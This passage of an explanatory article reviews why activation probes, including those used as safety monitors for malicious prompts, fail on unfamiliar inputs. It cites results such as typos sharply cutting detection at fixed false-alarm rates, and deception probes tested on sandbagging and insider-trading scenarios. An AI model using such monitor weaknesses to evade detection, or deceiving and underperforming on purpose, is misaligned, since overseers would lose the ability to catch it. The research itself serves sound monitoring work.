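# The reliability of activation probes on inputs unlike their training data

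## What activation probes are and how their reliability is tested

An activation probe is a small statistical model that uses a neural network's internal numbers to predict some property of the text the network is processing, such as whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful, or how strongly a language model would favour one task over others. Researchers use probes to study what information a language model carries, and companies have begun to use them as monitors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the work behind probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They credit the linear probe, the simplest kind, to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016. Probes are appealing largely because of their low cost. The network computes its internal numbers anyway, so a probe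 adds only a little arithmetic, whereas using a second language model to check every conversation could double the cost.

A probe that makes almost no mistakes on examples like its training data may do much worse on other inputs, and its predictions are occasionally reversed.

### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from earlier tokens. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. A ten-token sentence in a forty-layer model produces four hundred activations, so a probe's builder must choose which to use.

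The choice of token matters because these models process text from left to right, so the activation at a word in the middle of a sentence does not depend on the words after it. A probe meant to judge a whole sentence therefore usually uses an activation from the end, either at the final punctuation or at the marker that closes the user's message. Some probes instead use the average of the activations at all the tokens. To choose the layer, researchers mostly try several and keep the one that works best on examples set aside for that purpose.

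### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of the activation's entries, each multiplied by its weight. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations. The score rises as an activation moves along that direction and stays the same when the activation moves at right angles to it.

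To make a probe, researchers collect inputs with known labels, run them through the network, record one activation for each input, and then choose w and b. There are three common ways to choose them.

- Difference of means subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and uses the result as w.
- Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and picks the w and b that make the known labels most probable.
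- Ridge regression, for labels that are numbers, minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built a truth probe this way for Meta's Llama-2 models. Their simplest dataset contains true and false sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]." To find out which activations to read, they ran the model on a false statement that Chicago is in Canada and on a true one about Toronto. They then copied activations from the true run into the false run, one at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps at the last word of the statement and at the punctuation after it were among those with a clear effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they chose the activation over the closing punctuation mark at layer 15.

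As an invented example, suppose activations had only two entries, and true city statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 2). The difference of means is w = (2, −1), and setting b to −2.5 gives the midpoint between the two averages a score of zero. A new statement with activation (2.5, 1) scores 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is above zero, so the probe classifies it as true.

Different fitting methods can find different directions in the same data. When some other feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts w to separate the two classes in the training examples, while difference of means does not. Marks and Tegmark tested how each direction affects the model's behaviour by adding it to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary, which is called steering. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 makes the model treat false statements as it treats true ones, the difference-of-means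 direction from the city data reached 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The logistic-regression direction reached 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so high accuracy alone doesn't show which direction a probe has found.

### Accuracy, AUROC and correlation

To classify inputs with a probe, someone must set a threshold above which a score counts as positive. Accuracy is the share of inputs classified correctly at that threshold. It can make a probe look better than it is when one class is rare. If one message in a hundred is an attack, a probe that never flags anything is 99% accurate. People who build monitors therefore prefer to report the share of attacks caught at a fixed rate of false alarms.

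AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the probe ranks negative examples above positive ones more often than not.

A good AUROC does not guarantee a useful threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a linear probe's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. The same threshold flagged between 12% and 20% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. On one family of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), the probe for a Llama-2 model had an AUROC of 0.88 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. For example, if every attack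 scored higher than exactly 88% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.88, but a threshold that only the top 5% of harmless prompts exceeded would miss every attack.

Small changes to the input can do similar damage. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typos to each message and tested a probe for malicious prompts. Its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the share of malicious messages it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Resetting the threshold could not restore the original performance.

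For probes that predict a number, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation r between predictions and true values. It ranges from 1 (the points lie on a rising straight line) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (a falling line). A constant offset does not affect r, so a probe that scores every poem two points too high can still have r = 1 within poems and within maths tasks. That probe may nevertheless be wrong about many choices between a poem and a maths task.

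### Random splits and leave-one-out tests

All of these measures depend on which examples researchers keep back for testing. Marks and Tegmark used a random split, fitting each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and testing it on the other 20%. For the city probe, the test sentences have the same template and topic as the training sentences, so success on them is weak evidence that the probe works on other kinds of statement. They therefore also tested each probe on the whole of their other datasets, including translations of Spanish words, comparisons between numbers, and city statements with "not" inserted.

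In a leave-one-out test, researchers train a probe on all but one of several datasets, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each dataset has been left out once. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this test on 18 datasets to evaluate probes that detect malicious prompts. On a Llama 3.1 model, AUROC was 0.996 with random splits, 0.997 with the datasets' official test portions, and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four models, the gap between random and leave-one-out testing ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

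The composition of the pool explains part of the gap. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so for prompts from these datasets, anything in the activations that identifies the source also identifies the label. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset from the activations 89% of the time. But single-label datasets cannot explain the whole gap, because Fomin also found a gap of 12.5 points in accuracy on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. David and colleagues ran the same test on a larger pool of 29 datasets and saw AUROC drop from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design of the probe.

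Preference probes seem to lose relatively little accuracy on unfamiliar topics. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) used ridge regression to predict how much a model favours each of several thousand tasks. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the correlation was 0.867 on held-out tasks from familiar topics and 0.834 when one of 14 topics was left out of training at a time. For the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.872. These results are encouraging, but the left-out topics may still resemble the training data, since a probe trained without coding tasks has still seen thousands of other requests that a user might type to an assistant.

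### Four changes that take a probe out of distribution

An input is out of distribution when it differs systematically from the examples the probe was trained on. The term is vague unless we specify how the input differs, and four kinds of change recur in the research.

The most obvious way inputs can differ from a probe's training data is in topic, while the property being probed stays the same. For example, a truth probe trained on statements about cities might be applied to a statement about Spanish vocabulary, or a preference probe trained on data without fiction might be applied to a request for a short story.

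An input's wording or format can also change while its meaning stays the same, as in the typing-error experiment, and so can its length. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalize to very long ones, and that training on long inputs from the start took more than ten times the resources.

Earlier turns of a conversation may also alter the activations that a sentence produces, and so may a persona, the character a language model plays by default or because of a prompt or further training. Scoring a probe under these changes requires care, because a different output is not always an error. When Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play an evil character, their preference probe began to rate harmful tasks above harmless ones. That reversal may be correct, because the evil character's preferences differ from the default assistant's, whereas a similar reversal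 in a truth probe would be an error because the facts stay the same.

Finally, the model can change while the input stays the same. Developers often retrain their models, and each round of training can change the activations that an existing probe relies on. Results so far are mixed. Gilg and colleagues found essentially no transfer between the default Qwen assistant and a version that further training had made sadistic. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports successful transfer to a distilled model, which is one trained on another model's outputs.

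Real use tends to combine these changes. For example, a long conversation in which a user has persuaded an updated model to play a villain involves at least three of them.

### Why read preferences from activations

One obvious way to learn what a language model prefers is to ask it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview relies heavily on such self-reports but lists reasons to distrust them: the answers may repeat phrases from the training data, display the emotion that training rewarded, or follow the framing of the question. The card includes an assessment by Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that studies AI welfare. Eleos found that the model's reports about which tasks it preferred were largely consistent, but that among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted which ones it chose. For example, the model said it liked creative and complex tasks but did not pick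 them over concrete and simple ones.

Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares models' self-ratings on personality traits with their behaviour in test scenarios. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits higher self-ratings went with less of the behaviour. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), however, models rated their motivation for each task in one session and chose between tasks in another. Where a model chose consistently, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher on average. Some of the disagreement seems to come from how the questions are asked. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with their choices in described dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation between the two rose from about 0.2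 to about 0.7 once the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

The other way is to watch the model choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models pick between two tasks and then start work on the one they picked. The models steered away from questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear, a habit that a direct question might well have missed. But this method only works for choices an experimenter can stage. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had to ask models to compare outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", which can't be staged. Comparing options in pairs also takes many queries, even with a well-chosen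 sample, because a thousand options make 499,500 pairs.

A preference probe could avoid both problems. Researchers first assign each option in a training set a utility, a number fitted so that differences between utilities predict the model's pairwise choices. They then train a linear probe to predict each option's utility from the activations it produces. The probe can then estimate a new option's utility from one pass through the network, without the model having to make any choices. Gilg and colleagues present this as an efficient way to measure how models value tasks or outcomes, provided such probes generalise.

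Nearly everything depends on that condition. The probe gets its labels from choices, so where choices are available it mostly repeats what those choices already show, with less computation. It can add new information where nobody has observed any choices, but nobody can check it directly there. The formula w·x + b doesn't distinguish the two situations, because it gives a number for every activation, including one from a kind of option that was absent from the training data. Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe on tasks such as chat requests, maths problems and harmful requests, but it would also return a score for the parrot. It is unclear whether that score reflects how the model values the parrot, and whether it belongs on the same scale as the score for a maths problem.

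## Why a direction that fits the training data can fail elsewhere

A linear probe's training data rarely determines its direction uniquely. In any one dataset, many properties of the text are correlated, so many different weight vectors produce almost the same scores on that dataset. The fitting method returns one of these vectors, which may give quite different scores from the others on new data.

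### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two entries, v and t. The entry v holds how much a model values an option, and t holds a feature of the option's topic, such as how technical it is. In the training data, v and t are always equal because the options the model values happen to be the technical ones. A probe trained to predict v gives the score w₁v + w₂t, which equals (w₁ + w₂)v on this data, so any two weights that add up to 1 predict v perfectly. A probe with weights (1, 0) uses only v, but it gives the same score on every training example as a probe with weights (0, 1), which uses only t.

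Common fitting methods break the tie by choosing the minimum-norm fit, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. That sum is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), the lowest possible for two weights that add up to 1. Ridge regression keeps this direction because its penalty shrinks both weights equally here. *Task Shift* (2025) notes that gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains neural networks, reaches the minimum-norm fit without an explicit penalty when it minimises squared error. Difference of means also gives this direction. If v and t are both 1 for positive examples and both −1 for negative ones, the difference is (2, 2).

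Now suppose that on new data t varies independently of v, and more widely, with a variance of 4 against 1. The probe's score is 0.5v + 0.5t, and its correlation with v is

0.5 / √(0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4) = 0.5 / √1.25 ≈ 0.447

On data where t = −2v, the score is 0.5v − v = −0.5v, so the probe reverses the ranking of every pair of options. In both cases v still represents the model's valuation exactly, but the probe combines it with t, which did no harm in training.

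If a third entry, u, stayed at zero throughout training, any weight on it would increase the sum of squares without improving the fit, so the minimum-norm weight is zero. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for classifiers, which is that the minimum-norm solution lies in the span of the training activations, the set of directions reachable by adding and scaling them. If the model stores its valuation of some new kind of option in u, the probe cannot detect it. All such options get the same score when v and t are zero. If v and t vary for unrelated reasons, the scores differ and look informative, although they have nothing to do with value.

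A feature's scale also matters. If t had been three times v in training, the minimum-norm weights would be (0.1, 0.3), and t would supply 90% of the score. Holstege and colleagues show that larger features generally have more influence, because a high-variance direction needs only a small weight to have a large effect. They simulated 1,000 training examples in which a misleading feature, five times the size of the genuine one, matched the label 90% of the time. Logistic regression relied heavily on the misleading feature and used random noise to fit the exceptions. It did poorly on test data where the misleading feature matched the label only half the time.

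The proposed remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations and removes correlations between them so that every direction has the same variance. In the simulation, it made the classifier almost perfect, provided there were fewer noise features than training examples. But whitening depends on having some examples that break the usual relationship between t and v. If t equals v (or 3v) in every example, the data vary along only one direction, and whitening doesn't change the probe's direction.

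Similar problems occur outside simulations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often classify accurately while relying heavily on features that only accompany the concept they are meant to detect. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the design of the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) explains 70.6% of the variance in their performance, much more than the choice of layer or the way of combining tokens.

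### Wrong order or wrong threshold

In the worked example, the probe ranks the options in the wrong order, and moving the threshold can't correct that. A probe can also rank options correctly while its threshold stops working.

Suppose a probe's scores centre on +2 for positive examples and −2 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. A threshold of 0 catches about 98% of the positives. On new data every score drops by 3, as it would in the worked example if t were always 6 lower than v, so the classes centre on −1 and −5. The ranking of the examples doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.998, but only about 16% of the positives still exceed 0. Moving the threshold to −3 restores the probe's original accuracy.

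Finding the new threshold may not require labels. If half of the new examples are positive, the average score of an unlabelled sample is about −3. But if the share of positives is unknown, a low average could also mean that few examples are positive.

A poorly placed cutoff caused some of the errors in Fomin's leave-one-out tests of malicious-prompt detectors. With the usual cutoff, a predicted probability of 0.5, the F1 score over all the left-out prompts was 0.793. (F1 combines the share of malicious prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct.) The best cutoff, 0.01, raised F1 to 0.848, so many malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets must have had predicted probabilities far below 0.5. The right cutoff depends on the dataset, however, so 0.01 is no safer than 0.5 as a universal choice.

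Probes can also get worse at ranking examples, which lowers AUROC. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on one set of exam questions to tell correct from incorrect medical answers. AUROC fell by only 0.03 on medical specialties absent from training, but by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other exam collections. Differences in question format did not explain the larger drop. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports losses of between 0.04 and 0.27 in all six transfers of a probe between two collections of maths problems. In five of the six, the model's own probability of answering "yes" when acting as a judge did better than the probe. That experiment can't identify the cause of the losses, because the model's numerical precision and the permitted length of its replies changed along with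 the problems.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tried to make transferred probes safe by adjusting thresholds. The probes read activations near the end of a model's answer and predict whether the answer is correct. The researchers used seven question-answering datasets, covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. They trained each probe on six datasets and wanted it to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on the seventh.

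With the default threshold, the probes accepted 52% of correct answers and, on average, 34% of wrong ones. In the worst fifth of cases, they accepted 69% or more of the wrong answers. A cautious method that sets the threshold using several tasks at once cut the average for wrong answers to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct ones. Azizian and colleagues attribute this loss to poor ranking. Some of it could also come from tasks needing different thresholds, since a single cutoff that is safe on every task has to be high enough for the worst one.

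### How similar are two directions?

To find out why ranking failed, Azizian and colleagues compared the directions of probes trained on different tasks. They used cosine similarity, the dot product of two weight vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. They call these directions near-orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Probes with more similar directions transferred better, but the correlation was only 0.59. They also fitted sparse probes, in which most of the weights are zero. For most pairs of tasks, the entries that the two probes used overlapped by less than 15%.

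The ordinary cosine between two probe directions can mislead because it ignores how much activations vary in each direction and which entries vary together. In the worked example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 but give identical scores on the training data. The fitted probe (0.5, 0.5) has a cosine of 0.707 with (1, 0), which suggests fairly good agreement, but their scores correlate at only 0.447 when t varies independently with a variance of 4.

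Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a measure that includes this information. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity of two probes p and q is

M(p, q) = pᵀΣq / (√(pᵀΣp) × √(qᵀΣq))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. The superscript T marks the first vector as a row, so pᵀΣq is a single number. On centred data, this number is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the terms under the square roots are the variances of those scores. M is therefore the Pearson correlation between the scores. For p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (1, 0) in the worked example, M is 0.5 / (√1.25 × 1) = 0.447, which matches the earlier correlation because q's score is v itself.

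Ying and colleagues tested the measure M on truth probes for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For each pair of datasets, they trained a probe p on one and a probe q on the other, then tested p on q's dataset. A straight-line fit using M accounted for 98% of the variance in p's AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Activations in this model have 8,192 entries, but the effective number of dimensions in the data was below 100. Differences between probes in the thousands of remaining directions hardly affect their scores, but they do affect the ordinary cosine.

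A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), found an R² above 0.93 for the Mahalanobis cosine in every condition tested. The ordinary cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06. The tests used three models and 24 datasets, including some on gender classification, sentiment and topic.

They also explain why the relationship between M and AUROC is nearly linear. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If scores are normally distributed within each class, AUROC equals Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are also equally common and q separates them almost perfectly, M is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both are S-shaped functions of s, and their bends nearly cancel when one is plotted against the other. In the worked example, if v is always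 1 or −1 and t is normally distributed, then s = 1, M is 0.447 and AUROC is 0.76. The linear fit is less accurate when one class is rare, or when q is a difference-of-means probe (R² = 0.79).

Because both quantities depend on s, M can explain a failure but can't predict one. Computing M requires q, and fitting q requires labelled examples from the new data. Anyone with those labels can measure the old probe's AUROC directly, or use q instead. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that unsupervised methods might eventually supply q without labels. For now, nobody can compute M for a preference probe on options whose utilities haven't been measured.

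### Does a general direction exist?

Azizian and colleagues conclude that language models have several "geometries of truth", each specific to a task. Besides comparing probes from different tasks by their cosines, they built a probe for each task as a weighted sum of the six probes from the other tasks, choosing the weights using labelled examples from the task itself. This probe still did worse than one trained on that task from scratch. A more elaborate design, which routed each input among 16 small neural networks, transferred no better than a linear probe.

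Ying and colleagues reply that a general direction may exist even when probes transfer poorly, because the training data may not reveal it. The worked example supports this, since (1, 0) is right on every dataset but a researcher who has only the original training data will find (0.5, 0.5). Six tasks in which v and t are always equal would yield six copies of (0.5, 0.5), and no weighted sum of those copies gives (1, 0). A few examples in which v and t differ would make (1, 0) the only perfect fit. Similarly, Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their kinds of truth and lying together worked well on each, even though some probes trained on a single kind had transferred badly.

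The two groups' results are more similar than their conclusions. Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all seven tasks, and it performed only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. Adding up the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well. This suggests a jointly trained probe may be a combination of narrow directions, and Ying and colleagues consider the same explanation for their own general direction.

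A shared feature should carry over to an unfamiliar task, whereas a bundle may contain nothing that fits it. A probe's success on tasks included in its training is consistent with both accounts. A leave-one-out test is more informative. Azizian and colleagues ran one, and performance dropped substantially on every dataset. But the probe was trained on only six tasks, which may be too little variety for training to isolate a shared feature.

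### Restricting the probe to fewer directions

If a probe fails because it puts weight on features like t, one fix is to remove those features before fitting the probe, but it is hard to know which ones to remove.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) used principal components in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Yoo and Skapars trained deception probes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 231 role-play responses, in which the model had an opportunity to lie. They then tested the probes on scenarios about insider trading and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

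In one insider-trading scenario, an ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The table gives the AUROC for sandbagging and for the other insider-trading scenario, in which the model decides whether to admit that it used inside information.

| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
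| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from the new scenario to choose components. They started with none and repeatedly added whichever of the first 100 most improved AUROC on those examples, stopping at about 15, when adding more no longer helped. They then tested the resulting probe on other examples from the same scenario. Its weights still came from the role-play data alone, so choosing suitable components was enough to make that data useful elsewhere.

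That set is hard to recognise without the labels. The components with the highest variance did much worse in these two scenarios. The components with the largest weights in a role-play probe transferred about as poorly as the full probe, so the directions that mattered most in training were largely not the ones that transfer well.

The version that needs no labels from the new data uses ratings from another language model, GPT-5-mini. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest scores, described how they differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received it in both runs. This closed 78% of the gap to the label-based selection for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging.

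Some ratings look sensible but disagree with the labels. For example, GPT-5-mini gave a 3 to a component that contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status, but the label-based search had picked that component for both scenarios. With only one model and one training set, it is hard to say whether 78% or 25% is more typical.

Selecting components can't help in the worked example because the training data vary only along (1, 1). Value and topic therefore share a single component, and removing one removes the other. The method needs training data in which value and topic are not perfectly correlated.

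Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, took their directions from data separate from the probe's training data. They prompted a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. Each character answered ten questions about whether to disclose awkward facts. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character, and used the main principal components of these vectors as persona coordinates. To train a probe on an ordinary dataset, they reduced each activation to its position along the first three components and applied logistic regression to those three numbers. They did the same for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with five sycophantic characters and five blunt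 ones.

The tests covered five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. For most pairs of training and test sets, probes in persona coordinates transferred better than probes on the full activations, and the gains were largest where the full-activation probe had done badly. Some persona-coordinate probes did worse than full-activation probes on held-out examples from their own training dataset. The sycophancy test sets contained only 22 to 40 examples each, so their individual AUROC values are quite uncertain.

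Building the coordinates requires no labelled examples from the training set or the new data, but it does require someone who knows which behaviour to look for and can describe characters that do and don't show it. Mahadik and Skapars explored several other families of deceptive characters and report that adding more characters did not steadily improve the results.

Using separate data may reveal directions like u that selecting components from the training set would miss. Suppose that playing the characters changes v and u together, so that a persona coordinate equals v + u. If only v varies in the training examples, a probe trained on that coordinate learns a weight of 1 and will then respond to u on new data. But the characters might equally well produce the coordinate v + t, which would give the same faulty probe as before.

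### Has the probe failed, or the representation?

Restricting the directions a probe can use can help only if the new activations still contain information about the property. To check this, researchers train a new probe on labelled examples from the new data. If the new probe works, the information is present and the old probe used the wrong direction. In the experiments on deception and on correct answers, probes trained on the new data did well.

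*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes both kinds of failure in models that undergo further training. In one case, training pushed activations towards a reconstruction of themselves, which removed whatever the probe could not recover. Freshly trained probes also lost accuracy, which indicates that the information was gone. In the other case, continued training moved the representation away from the old probe's direction but left the information fully recoverable. Rotating the activations undid about half of this drift, and undoing the rest took a more general linear change involving roughly 16 to 64 dimensions.

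A linear probe fitted to the new data may fail because the information is at another layer or token, or in a form that no weighted sum of activations can recover. It may also succeed by using accidental correlations, which the new examples can contain too. If all the deceptive responses in the new data are longer than the honest ones, for example, the probe could reach a high AUROC just by measuring length.

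## Truth probes across datasets and kinds of falsehood

By 2024, researchers disagreed about how well truth probes carry over from one dataset to another. A forum post that year compared about 1,500 probes on a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, covering eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. It reports each probe's recovered accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset as a percentage of the accuracy that probes trained on that dataset can reach. Of the probes on middle and late layers, 36% had a recovered accuracy above 80%, and the best one averaged 92.8%. The post presents these results as evidence that the model has one general notion of truth.

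In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first found that probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly to others. They trained the probes for a smaller Llama-2 chat model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A logistic-regression probe was right 82.3% of the time on held-out TruthfulQA questions. On eight other datasets it averaged 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 63.3% for asking the model whether each answer was correct.

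Some of this conflict comes from how the two studies measured accuracy. For most datasets, the forum study only checked whether a right answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same question. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as true if its score was above zero, so a shift in all the scores could push accuracy towards 50% even if right answers still scored higher than wrong ones. Recovered accuracy is also a generous measure. If the best probe on a dataset is 70% accurate, a probe that is 56% accurate recovers 80% of that. Datasets from the same earlier paper also clustered together in the forum study's transfer results, which suggests that shared prompt formats account for some of the success.

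### Training on many datasets

Liu and colleagues suspected that their TruthfulQA probe had learned peculiarities of TruthfulQA, so they assembled 49 datasets covering 17 types of task. They trained probes on 41 of the datasets and tested them on the same eight as before. These eight covered three types of task absent from training: answering trivia and science questions from memory, summarising news, and completing sentences or stories.

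Average accuracy on the eight test datasets rose from 54.4% to 69.2% with logistic regression and reached 70.5% with difference of means. Asking the model directly gave 64.8% in this comparison. A difference-of-means probe for Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model, reached 77.1%. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, but adding more types of task helped, as one would expect if the original probe had relied on features that happened to accompany truth in TruthfulQA.

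Transfer was still incomplete. When the training data also included examples from the eight test datasets, logistic regression averaged 79.1% accuracy, and its accuracy on one collection of news summaries rose from 64% to 90%. Some of that increase may have little to do with truth, because Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write false answers for most of the datasets that came with only correct ones. A probe trained on examples from such a dataset could learn to recognise GPT-4's style.

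### Negation

Negation is a simple test of whether a probe detects truth, because adding "not" to a sentence changes its truth value and little else. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann applied this test to Azaria and Mitchell's probe design, a small four-layer neural network. They trained these probes on a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters, using statements about animals, cities, companies and similar topics.

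The probes were right about scientific facts, a topic left out of training, 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. They were right about negated versions of such facts only 37% to 41% of the time. A probe that ignored "not" would score around 18% on these, because it would be wrong about a negated sentence whenever it was right about the original. So the probes did respond to "not", but too weakly to classify most negated facts correctly. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

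Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that uses no truth labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to make the sum of two penalties small:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first penalty requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, as they should. The second discourages outputs of 0.5 for everything. But a probe can satisfy both by giving 1 to every sentence without a negation and 0 to every sentence with one. The probe at the last layer learned almost exactly this solution. Its outputs averaged 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, and its accuracy was 55%.

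They argue that better data can only partly solve the problem. To label training examples, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes and which the model could know. Among such statements, the true ones also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify online and socially acceptable to assert. A probe that had learned "true and commonly believed" would pass every test built from these statements, but could fail on disputed or unknown ones, where people most want a probe. Training without labels doesn't solve the problem either. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1, so consistency alone can't single out truth.

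Their other objection is that even an accurate probe may not show what a model believes. Someone could forecast share prices accurately by predicting the opposite of whatever an always-wrong uncle says, but the forecasts wouldn't be the uncle's beliefs, and he wouldn't act on them. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents truth. It must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be capable of being wrong, but a probe's accuracy is relevant only to the first condition.

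Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the negation failures to the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. However, their criterion for success was lenient, since they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

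How well a truth probe generalizes also depends on its layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a probe at every layer of the 32-layer, instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 8, a probe trained on affirmative city statements was already almost perfect on other affirmative ones. But between layers 4 and 10, such probes had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, meaning they scored the false statement higher in nearly every true-false pair. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both.

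Poulis and colleagues examined this change using two directions that Bürger and colleagues had proposed. The general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, while the reversing direction flips for negated statements. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 9%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for this size of Llama-3.1, so the choice of layer might partly explain their failures on two topics. The probes in *Still No Lie Detector* read the last few layers of an older model, so their failures can't be explained by reading too early a layer.

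### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

The experiments so far varied the topic or grammar of statements, but falsehoods can also differ in why they are false or why the model produces them. Ying and colleagues built datasets that vary these reasons, mainly to test the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B.

Five of the datasets contain different kinds of true and false claim:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
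- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as who carried the ring to Mordor
- ethical, where the model judges whether a described action is wrong

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims in every set except the ethical one. It wrote true claims first, then used several methods to write false versions of them, so that the false claims wouldn't all contain "not".

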